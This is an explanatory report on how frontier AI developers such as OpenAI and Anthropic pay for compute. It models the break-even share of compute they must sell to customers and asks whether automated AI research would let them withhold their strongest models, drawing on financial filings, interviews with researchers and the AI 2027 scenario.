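# Whether AI developers will still need outside revenue once AI automates AI research

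## How AI developers pay for computing power, and what automated research would change

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main cost is now computing power, or compute, which comes from enormous numbers of specialised chips. Customers cover part of this cost by subscribing to chatbots or coding tools, or by paying for each use of a model through a programming interface. Investors and lenders cover much of the rest because they expect customers to pay more later.

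AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. If they come to do most of it, a developer may gain more by running its strongest model on its own research than by selling access to that model. Analysts disagree about whether a developer could afford this, since the customers it would turn away help pay for its chips.

### What developers use compute for

Analysts often measure compute by the electric power the chips draw. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), those 1.9 gigawatts supported computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its capacity in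 gigawatts grew about threefold.

Some of this compute goes to experiments with new model designs, data mixtures and training settings. Some goes to the training runs that produce the models a developer uses or sells. The rest goes to inference, which means running a finished model and takes chip time for every answer and line of code. Only inference for paying customers brings in money directly.

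Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, that AI developers use about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for development (the training of actual models) and 40% for inference. Development's share is small because a developer can coordinate only a limited number of chips in one run. Patel put the initial training of Anthropic's Mythos, one of the most capable models of 2026, at under 200 megawatts for roughly two months, a small part of the compute the company then held. The proportions are Patel's estimate, not figures disclosed by a company.

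Research and inference are also less distinct than they appear from the percentages. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model repeatedly attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on the results. Each attempt is inference that no customer pays for. An AI system working as a researcher also performs inference, on chips that could otherwise serve customers.

### Who pays for it

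In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper from a Washington think tank, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) divide AI customers into businesses, consumers, governments, and a company's own operations, where AI can raise revenue indirectly, for instance by targeting advertisements better. Businesses bring in most of the revenue even at OpenAI, which became known for a consumer chatbot, its president said in November 2026 (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). Anthropic relies on large accounts. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000, and about 250 brought at least $10 million (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

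Equity investors buy shares hoping they will gain value. Their money covered the shortfall at OpenAI in 2025, when the company took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus for its stock market listing. The listing raised another $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has put off a listing until 2027. It is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has completed the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

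Lenders often finance developers indirectly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described how a cloud company that wants to build a data centre first signs a developer as a customer, then borrows against the developer's commitment in the credit markets. The cloud company owes the debt, and the developer pays rent. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Lenders who finance Anthropic's data centres in this way depend on its future income, although they have lent it nothing.

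Suppliers and cloud partners also fund AI developers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, compete with it and buy its models. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and it received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025. Gertz and Kilcrease refer to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a developer that spends the money on the supplier's products. A supplier can accept a lower return on such an investment than an ordinary shareholder would, because some of the money comes back as sales.

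Other AI developers are funded by a parent company's other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, and both pay for much of it with advertising revenue. Their AI divisions get only part of this compute. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. A parent company can support its developer for some years without needing it to sell models, but it also considers whether it could earn more from the chips in other ways. For example, the rocket company SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed in 2026 to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 to Anthropic, a direct rival of xAI, as Forlini reports.

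### Revenue, costs and capacity in late 2026

Patel estimated in August that OpenAI started 2026 with 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with less, and that each would end the year with more than 5. By the same estimates, renting a megawatt costs $10 million to $15 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue per megawatt used to serve customers had gone as high as $50 million. A few years earlier, OpenAI sold the output of GPT-4 for less than it cost to produce.

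*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares both companies' third-quarter results, which allow a check on these numbers. Adjusted figures leave out certain costs, and annualised revenue is revenue from a recent month or so scaled up to a year.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10bn | $16.96bn | Dina |
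| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50% | about 47% | Dina |
| Operating loss | $10.9bn (adjusted) | $567m | Dina |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% | Dina |
| Annualised revenue | about $50bn (end of September) | about $81bn (end of October) | Dina; EconoTimes |
| Capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | about 1.4 GW | Epoch AI |
| Capacity forecast, end of 2026 | above 5 GW | above 5 GW | Dwarkesh Podcast |

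The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

Patel's capacity figures are consistent with what the companies spend. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Forlini. At that rate, a year's spending would pay for 1.5 to 2.2 gigawatts at Patel's rents. In the twelve months from October 2026, the company owes $70.7 billion under its contracts, nearly all of it for compute and the supporting infrastructure, which would pay for 4.7 to 7.1 gigawatts. The conversion is rough because the contracts cover more than chip rental, but the increase is consistent with Anthropic passing 5 gigawatts around the end of the year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At the same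 rents, that would pay for an average of 3.3 to 5 gigawatts, which is consistent with growth from 2 gigawatts to more than 5.

Patel's upper estimate of $50 million in revenue per megawatt is best read as a high figure for one company in a good period. If 40% of Anthropic's second-quarter compute served customers, about $2.2 billion of chip time earned $11.6 billion, or about $5 for every dollar. The same calculation for the first half gives about $4.60, using the totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Both ratios are near the top of Patel's range, where a megawatt that rents for $10 million brings in $50 million. But the 40% is Patel's own figure, so this calculation cannot confirm it. On the same assumptions, OpenAI earned much less per megawatt. If it held about 4 gigawatts in the third quarter and used 1,600 megawatts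 of them for inference, each of those megawatts earned around $25 million a year.

Projections from the spring of 2026 that these companies would first turn a profit in 2028 and 2030 are out of date. According to the newsletter Augment Pulse, Anthropic told investors to expect its first operating profit, $559 million, in the second quarter of 2026, and warned that profit might fall in later quarters as payments for compute came due. In the third quarter it made a small operating loss. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of the year also show a loss of about $80 billion, but Mowshowitz attributes it to an accounting effect, because the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

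OpenAI's adjusted loss, by contrast, grew by $800 million in the third quarter, and customers covered a little under half of its costs. In August, Patel had relayed a belief that the company might reach a profit that quarter.

### Revenue, outside capital and the strongest model

People often conflate three needs when they argue about whether AI developers will need customers. A developer may need to earn revenue, raise outside capital, or sell its strongest model, and it can have some of these needs without the others.

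A developer needs revenue when it has no other way to cover its running costs, and a large cash reserve can delay that. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, more than the $70.7 billion it owes under its contracts over the following year. On those two numbers alone, it could stop selling for a year and still pay for its chips. It could not do so for long, because it expects to incur $451.6 billion in costs under the same contracts by the end of 2030.

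AI developers need outside capital mainly because they are growing. A developer that triples its capacity in a year has to commit to next year's chips before next year's customers have paid, so even a profitable company may want investors. Patel said that at both leading developers, revenue pays for more and more of the business and new capital speeds up its expansion. Most investors and lenders provide money because they expect customers to supply a return, so a developer that lives on their capital will still need customers later. An investor who expected the return to come from somewhere else would be an exception.

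A developer can earn revenue without selling its strongest model, because customers will also pay for an older or more limited one. In August 2026 Patel said that OpenAI was holding back its Astra model, and Anthropic a successor to Mythos, over safety concerns and regulation. Both companies' revenue still grew by almost half that quarter. This is weak evidence that withholding a model loses little revenue, since each company was still selling models close to the frontier. Patel expected withholding to hurt revenue over time, as rival models become competitive again and the developer's revenue per megawatt stalls or falls.

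### What automated research would change

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of research jobs at a typical AI developer. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them, fix bugs, and build datasets and practice environments for models. Toner and colleagues use "automation" for any use of AI that speeds up this work. A stricter sense matters for developers' finances, so here "automated AI research" means AI systems doing most of the work of both groups, including choosing, running and interpreting the experiments.

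As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading developers and carry out a growing share of their research. People still steer much of the work, so it is not yet fully automated, but the developers intend it to be. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company makes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

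A developer can pursue that plan with models it never releases. Internal deployment is the use of a model only inside the company that built it. A mild form is already routine. Toner and colleagues found that developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Withholding goes further, in that the developer keeps a finished model from customers, either permanently or for a period.

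Automating AI research raises the opportunity cost of serving customers, because it gives the same chips a more valuable alternative use. A developer that moves a megawatt of computing power from serving customers to research still pays rent on it and gives up as much as $50 million a year in revenue. Human researchers can make good use of only so many extra chips. If a model does the research, extra chips can run more copies of it, and the results may be worth more to the developer than the lost sales. Patel expects developers to reason this way and devote a shrinking share of their compute to serving customers, even as each megawatt used for that earns more.

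Patel also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the shift had already begun. Anthropic was adding compute every month, but its revenue was rising more slowly than earlier in the year, and Patel concluded that more of the new chips were going to research. Mowshowitz instead attributes the slowdown to users disliking several of Anthropic's models at a time when OpenAI's were improving. Revenue growth would slow whether customers left or Anthropic moved chips to research, so outsiders cannot tell which happened without figures from the company on how it divides its compute.

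Even on Patel's view, the reason to run so much inference for customers is that it pays for more research compute. The dispute is over whether that reason would still hold if AI systems did most of a developer's research. The developer might then be able to keep its strongest models from customers and still pay for its compute, but it is disputed whether it could do so for years rather than months, and whether it would do better that way than by selling them.

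One view is that developers will no longer need customers, because automated research would put a developer so far ahead that investors, a government or the products of its own models would pay for its chips. The opposite view is that developers will need customers more than before, because automated research uses more computing power than human research did and only sales to the wider economy can pay for it. An intermediate forecast is that developers will sell weaker models to pay for computing power and keep their best models for internal research.

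## How much of its compute a developer must sell to pay for the rest

Each of these views depends on what share of its compute a developer must devote to paying customers so that it can afford the rest. The short calculation below illustrates that share with round numbers and leaves out most items in a company's accounts. "Selling" compute here means running models on it for customers, not renting out the chips.

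### The break-even share

Suppose a developer has C gigawatts of compute and each gigawatt costs c a year. The developer serves customers with a share s of its compute, and each gigawatt serving customers brings in revenue r. Investors and lenders add F a year. If there are no other costs, the developer's income is s × C × r + F and its bill is c × C. Setting the two equal gives the break-even share, the fraction of its compute a developer must use for paying customers to cover its whole compute bill:

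s = (c − F/C) / r

The base case sets c, the yearly rent for a gigawatt, at $12 billion, which is within Patel's range. It sets r, the yearly revenue from a gigawatt serving customers, at $50 billion, Patel's high figure for Anthropic. Without outside capital, the break-even share is 12/50, or 24%. A developer with 5 gigawatts would owe $60 billion a year and could pay it by running 1.2 gigawatts for customers. Outside capital of $20 billion a year would lower that developer's share to 16%, and $60 billion a year would lower it to zero.

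SemiAnalysis's *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) uses the same cost, about $12 billion per gigawatt, which assumes that a chip rents for $3 an hour. Owning a data centre can be cheaper than renting. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, or $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three.

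When F is zero, only the ratio of c to r matters:

| Case | c | r | Break-even share | Left for research, out of 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $12bn | $50bn | 24% | 3.8 GW |
| Better models double r | $12bn | $100bn | 12% | 4.4 GW |
| Withholding the best model halves r | $12bn | $25bn | 48% | 2.6 GW |
| c and r both double | $24bn | $100bn | 24% | 3.8 GW |

Better models reduce the share of its compute a developer must sell, but never to zero. Each doubling of r frees half as much compute for research as the one before, so the first frees 0.6 gigawatts and the next would free 0.3. If chip owners raise their prices as fast as the models improve, the developer frees no compute.

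The table also shows the most research compute a developer could gain by dropping its customers. If someone else paid for all its compute, research compute in the base case would rise from 3.8 gigawatts to 5, about a third. If the developer instead kept its customers and tripled its total compute, research would get 11.4 gigawatts at the same split. A developer would therefore gain much more research compute by growing than by taking chips back from customers.

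### Estimates for real companies

The break-even share differs greatly between companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That is below the 40% that Patel gave for developers in general. The bill was $8.9 billion, so at most about $3 billion of compute brought in the $16.3 billion of revenue that EconoTimes reported. On those figures, Anthropic's break-even share was no more than 18%. The true share could be higher if some of the revenue came from models running on cloud partners' chips whose cost is not in the bill.

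OpenAI's break-even share was probably much higher. At roughly $25 billion in annual revenue for each gigawatt serving its customers, it would have to sell 48% of its compute to break even. Selling 40% would leave it short, which is consistent with its losses. An older estimate from Epoch AI put OpenAI's revenue while it was selling GPT-5 at about $6 billion and its inference costs at $4 billion, which implies a break-even share of two thirds.

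Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar toy model on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. It uses the other half for training and makes a $50 billion profit. In this example r is three times c, so the developer could break even by selling a third of its compute.

The break-even share is the smallest share of its compute that a developer can sell and still pay for the rest from its own income. Amodei, who sees returns to research compute as roughly logarithmic, did not expect developers to sell that little. With logarithmic returns, each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute before it. Raising research from 50% to 70% of the total multiplies research compute by only 1.4, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Patel, by contrast, expects developers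 to keep cutting the share they sell. How close a developer goes to the break-even share depends on what it expects from further research.

A developer also cannot freely choose how much compute it sells. According to Amodei, a developer decides how much compute to buy a year or two ahead, and demand then determines how much of it customers use. If demand is weak, the company loses money but has more chips left for research, while strong demand makes it profitable and leaves its researchers with less compute.

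### Growth

The formula so far covers a developer that stays the same size. Suppose instead that last year's income has paid for this year's compute, and this year's sales must pay for three times as much compute next year. The share becomes:

s = 3c / r

In the base case, a developer must sell 36/50, or 72%, of its compute to cover its next compute bill. A developer with 5 gigawatts that sells 40% of them earns $100 billion. Its next bill, for 15 gigawatts, is $180 billion, so it needs $80 billion from elsewhere. If it triples its compute again at the same prices and still sells 40%, it needs $240 billion from elsewhere the year after.

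Each leading developer's compute has recently grown roughly threefold a year. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast extended that trend to 18 gigawatts per developer at the end of 2027 and 54 at the end of 2028. Patel thought 54 gigawatts would be hard to reach, because the two leading developers would have to outbid everyone else for most of the world's new compute.

The same formula gives how fast a developer can grow using only its own sales revenue. At 40% sold, the base-case developer can pay for 1.67 times its current compute, or 67% growth a year. If better models double r, it needs to sell only 36% of its compute to triple, and it no longer needs outside capital. If withholding its best model halves r, it would have to sell 144% of its compute to triple, which is impossible. Withholding is therefore much harder for a developer that wants to triple than for one that wants to stay the same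 size.

Amodei used a similar example to explain why developers lose money even when their models are profitable. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. That same year, the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it ends up $7 billion short.

The 72% is a strict case because it assumes a developer must have the money before the new chips earn any. Developers rent most of their compute and pay for much of it as they use it. If each year's sales only have to cover that year's rent, the break-even share stays at 24% however fast the developer grows. But 24% of 15 gigawatts is 3.6 gigawatts, and this developer sold only 2 gigawatts the year before. Its revenue must therefore rise from $100 billion to $180 billion within a year, and it has to sign the rental contracts before it knows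 whether that will happen. Amodei said a company that committed to $1 trillion of compute a year and then took in $800 billion would go bankrupt. Outside capital protects a developer against such a shortfall, even if its sales would cover the rent in an average year.

Anthropic's finances fit this pattern. The company could pay for the compute it was already using, and it needs outside money mainly for what it plans to add. It had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, and at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that by then it had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure, about half of it by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045.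 That is six times what it had available, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has signed for.

A developer could sell a smaller share of its compute if its compute grew more slowly. Amodei expects growth to slow eventually, because compute cannot keep tripling in an economy that grows far more slowly, even if AI raises economic growth to 10% or 20% a year. Under the strict version, a developer whose compute grew by 20% a year would have to sell 29% of it, close to the 24% it would have to sell with no growth.

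### What the model leaves out

Compute is only part of what a developer pays for. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and expenses of $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and that a little more than half of the expenses were for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic therefore made an operating loss even though its revenue was nearly twice its compute bill. If other costs are almost as large as the compute bill, they almost double the break-even share, from 24% to nearly 48%. The 48% figure is an upper limit because some of Anthropic's expenses used no cash, such as $2 billion of third-quarter charges for matching employees' donations and the part of staff pay that it gives in shares.

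Taxes matter more to a growing developer than to one that only breaks even, because they fall mainly on profit. A developer that saves this year's surplus to buy chips next year may first owe tax on it.

Cloud companies also take part of the revenue when they sell a developer's models. If they kept 20% of all revenue, the developer would receive $40 billion per gigawatt instead of $50 billion, and its break-even share would rise from 24% to 30%.

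A May 2026 comment on the forum essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* combines several of these costs in a rough estimate of how much research compute Anthropic could pay for before it stopped making a profit. The commenter assumed annualised revenue of $44 billion from one gigawatt of inference. Half of that gigawatt was Anthropic's own compute, on which it kept 72% of the revenue after the cost of serving customers. On the other half, which belonged to cloud companies, it kept 30%. This left about $22 billion. The commenter concluded that Anthropic would break even with one gigawatt of research compute, at a cost of $15 billion.

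On that estimate, Anthropic had to sell half of its compute to break even, while the simple formula gives about a third at the same prices. Part of the difference is the cloud companies' cut, which raises the share to about 40%. The rest is the $7 billion left after paying for research compute, which would have to go to staff and other costs if the company only broke even.

The commenter doubted that Anthropic could get a full gigawatt for research so soon, and thought it might therefore make a profit without wanting to. Anthropic reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter, its only profitable quarter of the last seven. It returned to a loss in the third, when it spent $5 billion on compute under short-term agreements. Such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, according to the company's filing, which Nolan quotes.

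The model also simplifies by using one average cost and one average revenue for every gigawatt, though the cost and revenue of an additional gigawatt can be very different. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that large amounts of compute available at short notice cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. At that price, a gigawatt that earns $50 billion from customers covers its own cost but leaves nothing for research. The same analysts estimate from a simulation that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn more than $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips by selling at their API prices. That is twice the base-case r, but not every gigawatt would earn that much, since some customers pay less than those prices and a developer may have to lower them to sell more. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth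 between the second and third quarters.

If each additional gigawatt sold brings in less revenue, a developer that cuts its sales can break even by selling a smaller share of its compute, but one that wants to grow may not be able to sell enough to pay for it. Suppose the first gigawatt a developer sells brings in $60 billion, the second adds $40 billion, the third adds $20 billion and a fourth adds nothing. A developer that sells two gigawatts earns an average of $50 billion from each, as in the base case. If it has 5 gigawatts and sells only one instead of two, it loses $40 billion in revenue, and the remaining $60 billion still covers its whole bill. Its break-even share is therefore 20%, compared with 24% in the base case. If it wants to triple its compute, it needs $180 billion, but the most it can earn from sales is $120 billion.

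## What researchers and forecasters expect developers to do

A developer that could break even by selling a quarter of its compute might still choose to sell much more. It might also sell a lot of compute while keeping its best model for internal use. Researchers have said in interviews what they expect developers to do, and forecasters have written scenarios that include a fictional developer's income and compute budget.

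### Interviews with 25 researchers

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether companies would release AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research or keep them internal, and how the companies would use them. Participants who said "internal" generally meant that the public and customers would not get the model, though a government might.

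Of the twenty participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected them to release the models publicly, and six gave a mixed or conditional answer. Three participants thought the outcome would differ between companies.

Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. This prediction is broader, and is consistent with expecting developers to sell a weaker version and keep the stronger one. They do not show how they arrived at 17. Ten expected internal use and six gave mixed answers, which makes only 16, so at least one of the 17 either expected release or had no clear view on it. A safer figure is the ten of 25 who clearly expected developers to withhold these models.

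It is also unclear how capable a model those ten had in mind. The interviewers asked about systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". By 2026, developers were using such models in their own research and then selling many of them, so the prediction, taken literally, has already failed. But 17 participants described a progression from coding assistants to systems that make discoveries on their own. It is too early to judge the prediction for those later systems.

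### The reasons they gave

Field and colleagues counted how many interviews contained each argument:

| Expected outcome | Argument | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Selling the model would help competitors | 12 |
| Internal use | Compute is scarce, and customers would use up what research needs | 10 |
| Internal use | Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Release | Developers need revenue and investors | 10 |
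| Release | Governments would intervene | 7 |
| Release | Some companies' business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| Release | Outside customers have expertise that developers lack | 4 |
| Release | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

The same participant could give arguments on both sides. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews, but only four participants clearly expected developers to release their research models to the public. At least six people therefore recognised the pressure without clearly predicting that it would lead to release.

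A startup founder said that withholding a model is expensive because developers "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. Some participants added that no developer could afford to withhold a model while its competitors were selling theirs. Others thought the pressure to sell would vary, because a research group inside a large technology company depends less on selling model access than an independent developer does.

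A former frontier researcher gave an example of the opposite case, in which $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. That ten-to-one return is about twice what Anthropic earned per dollar it spent on compute to serve customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to the estimate given earlier. But the developer gets this return as research, and it still needs cash to pay for its chips.

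A PhD student expected developers to keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper models trained on the larger models' outputs, a process called distillation. The student thought that selling the largest models would be uneconomical and would let competitors distil them too. Those who expected secrets to leak anyway pointed to staff changing jobs, espionage and rivals making the same discoveries independently.

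One researcher at a frontier developer gave two of the arguments for release. The researcher said that if a company kept such a model to itself, "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them", and also thought developers would gain more by trading with the rest of the world, because they know far less about other fields than about AI. Other participants expected milder government action, such as transparency rules, evaluations and guaranteed access for public agencies. These measures would let more people see the models but would not necessarily bring in revenue. Governments can also restrict sales. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) notes that after the interviews the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos.

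In the same essay, Field describes a possible "incentive flip", when a model speeds up research so much that keeping it is worth more than selling it. The ten participants who expected internal use were in effect predicting that developers would reach this point and could afford to keep the model to themselves.

The study can show which arguments researchers find persuasive, but its percentages are rough, partly because the sample was not random. Ten participants came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants, and seven were chosen because they had published on AI-assisted research or on the idea that AI could improve itself. Field alone devised the categories of argument, and no second person checked them. The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the transcripts by view on release into four categories: public, internal, uncertain or conditional,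 and no clear position. Field's essay describes the six participants with mixed answers as expecting a hybrid of release and withholding, but some of them may have been unsure, since their category also covered uncertainty.

The interviews also predate the 2026 surge in revenue and Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised four times the $20 billion a year that the founder mentioned. Developers would now lose more revenue by withholding a model, but Anthropic, at least, also has a much larger reserve to fund itself if it does.

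### What a fictional developer releases and withholds

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, describes month by month what a leading developer might do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote it. The scenario calls the developer OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. Field and colleagues planned to ask interview participants about this scenario before asking about release, so the participants' answers are not fully independent of it.

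| Model | Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Releases it after using it internally, once competitors have matched the previous public model |
| Agent-1-mini | Late 2026 | Releases it at a tenth of Agent-1's cost |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Withholds it and uses it to triple the pace of research on algorithms |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Withholds it and runs 200,000 copies as programmers |
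| Agent-3-mini | July 2027 | Releases it at a tenth of Agent-3's cost, after competitors release strong models |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Withholds it, and the public learns of it through a leak in October |

OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous, but it also wants to focus on its own research. It releases Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini in response to competitors, and a shortage of money never forces it to release a model. Agent-3-mini is weaker than Agent-3 but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. OpenBrain therefore sells a cheaper model and keeps the best one, which is the mixed strategy that some of Field and colleagues' participants described.

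In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini about six months after deciding to withhold Agent-2, and it can keep selling its older models in the meantime. Anthropic's cash in late 2026 would cover its compute contracts for longer than that, even with no sales. Withholding a model for a short period therefore looks affordable, but the scenario does not test whether a developer could do so for years.

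### How the scenario divides and pays for compute

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates how the leading developer would divide its compute:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
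| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Most of the compute taken from customers and training goes to experiments. Running the AI researchers never takes more than 6%, because Dean expects there to be plenty of them but too little compute to test their ideas. The share for customers falls partly because the developer delays releasing its newest models while using them to speed up its own research. But total compute grows so quickly that the amount used to serve customers still rises, from the equivalent of about 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to 2 million in late 2027.

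Dean also projects revenue and compute costs:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4bn | $14bn | $45bn | $140bn |
| Compute cost | $6bn | $16bn | $40bn | $100bn |

On these numbers, revenue from customers covers all of OpenBrain's compute costs from 2026 onwards. The scenario itself gives OpenBrain only $35 billion of revenue in 2026, which would leave it $5 billion short of those costs. Either way, OpenBrain depends on customers even as it gives them a smaller share of its compute.

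Dean projected revenue by extending OpenAI's early growth and assuming that it would gradually slow. Dean also cites the forecasting firm FutureSearch, which studied how quickly the fastest-growing companies had gone from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. FutureSearch projected that the leading developer would reach $100 billion in mid-2027, about four years after reaching $1 billion. No earlier company had grown that fast, but FutureSearch found that the time needed had been falling.

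The forecast requires each dollar spent on compute for customers to bring in more revenue over time. Dean's quarterly estimates put total compute spending in 2027 at $120 billion, somewhat above the annual figure in the table. About $20 billion of that serves customers, and it would have to bring in the $140 billion of revenue, or $7 per dollar. Anthropic earned about $5 per dollar in the second quarter of 2026, on the earlier estimate. By late 2027, when only 13% of compute serves customers, OpenBrain would need about $7.70 per dollar just to cover its compute bill.

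Earning that much may be difficult for a developer that withholds its best models. Dean expects much of the revenue growth to come from AI agents that can do a remote worker's job. But in the scenario, OpenBrain releases nothing new in the first half of 2027, and Agent-3-mini, its "cheap remote worker", does not go on sale until July. Dean does not calculate how much revenue OpenBrain would lose by waiting.

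Dean forecasts a compute bill of $100 billion in 2027, more than twice the previous year's revenue, so someone else has to commit money to the new data centres in advance. He expects Microsoft and Amazon to build many of them for the developers in which they have invested, and the leading developer to spend about $90 billion on its own data centres. Dean models revenue explicitly but assumes that outside capital will be available, without setting out what return these investors would demand or whether they would keep building for a developer that sold less.

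The government plays a smaller financial role. The US Department of Defense gives OpenBrain more contracts from late 2026, but the scenario does not give their value. In August 2027 the White House also draws up a contingency plan to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50% without customers having to pay for the increase.

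Revenue has so far been close to or above Dean's forecast. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, against a projected $14 billion. Dean expected the leading developer to reach an annualised $50 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. These results make it more plausible that customers will pay for large amounts of compute, but they are weaker evidence about 2027, when OpenBrain withholds Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 in the scenario. Dean calls the division of compute "a best guess not an informed forecast", and both that division and the financial projections depend on AI advancing as fast as it does in the scenario.

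### Later forecasts

The AI Futures Project has since used revenue mainly to measure AI progress. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) began using revenue to predict when AI will be able to replace a developer's software engineers. The group found that the leading developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, and extended that trend to the revenue it would expect from a developer with such an AI. It acknowledges that this method leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers. Withholding models from customers would also distort the measure, because a developer's revenue could stall while its internal models kept improving.

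The group's model also takes compute trends as an input and does not calculate whether developers can pay for that compute. Its forecasts describe what would happen if progress were as fast as technically feasible. They therefore cannot show whether a lack of customers would slow a developer down.

*AI 2040*, another AI Futures Project scenario, published in July 2026, is a recommendation. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay the development of AI far beyond human ability until 2040, so it does not predict what developers would do if left alone.

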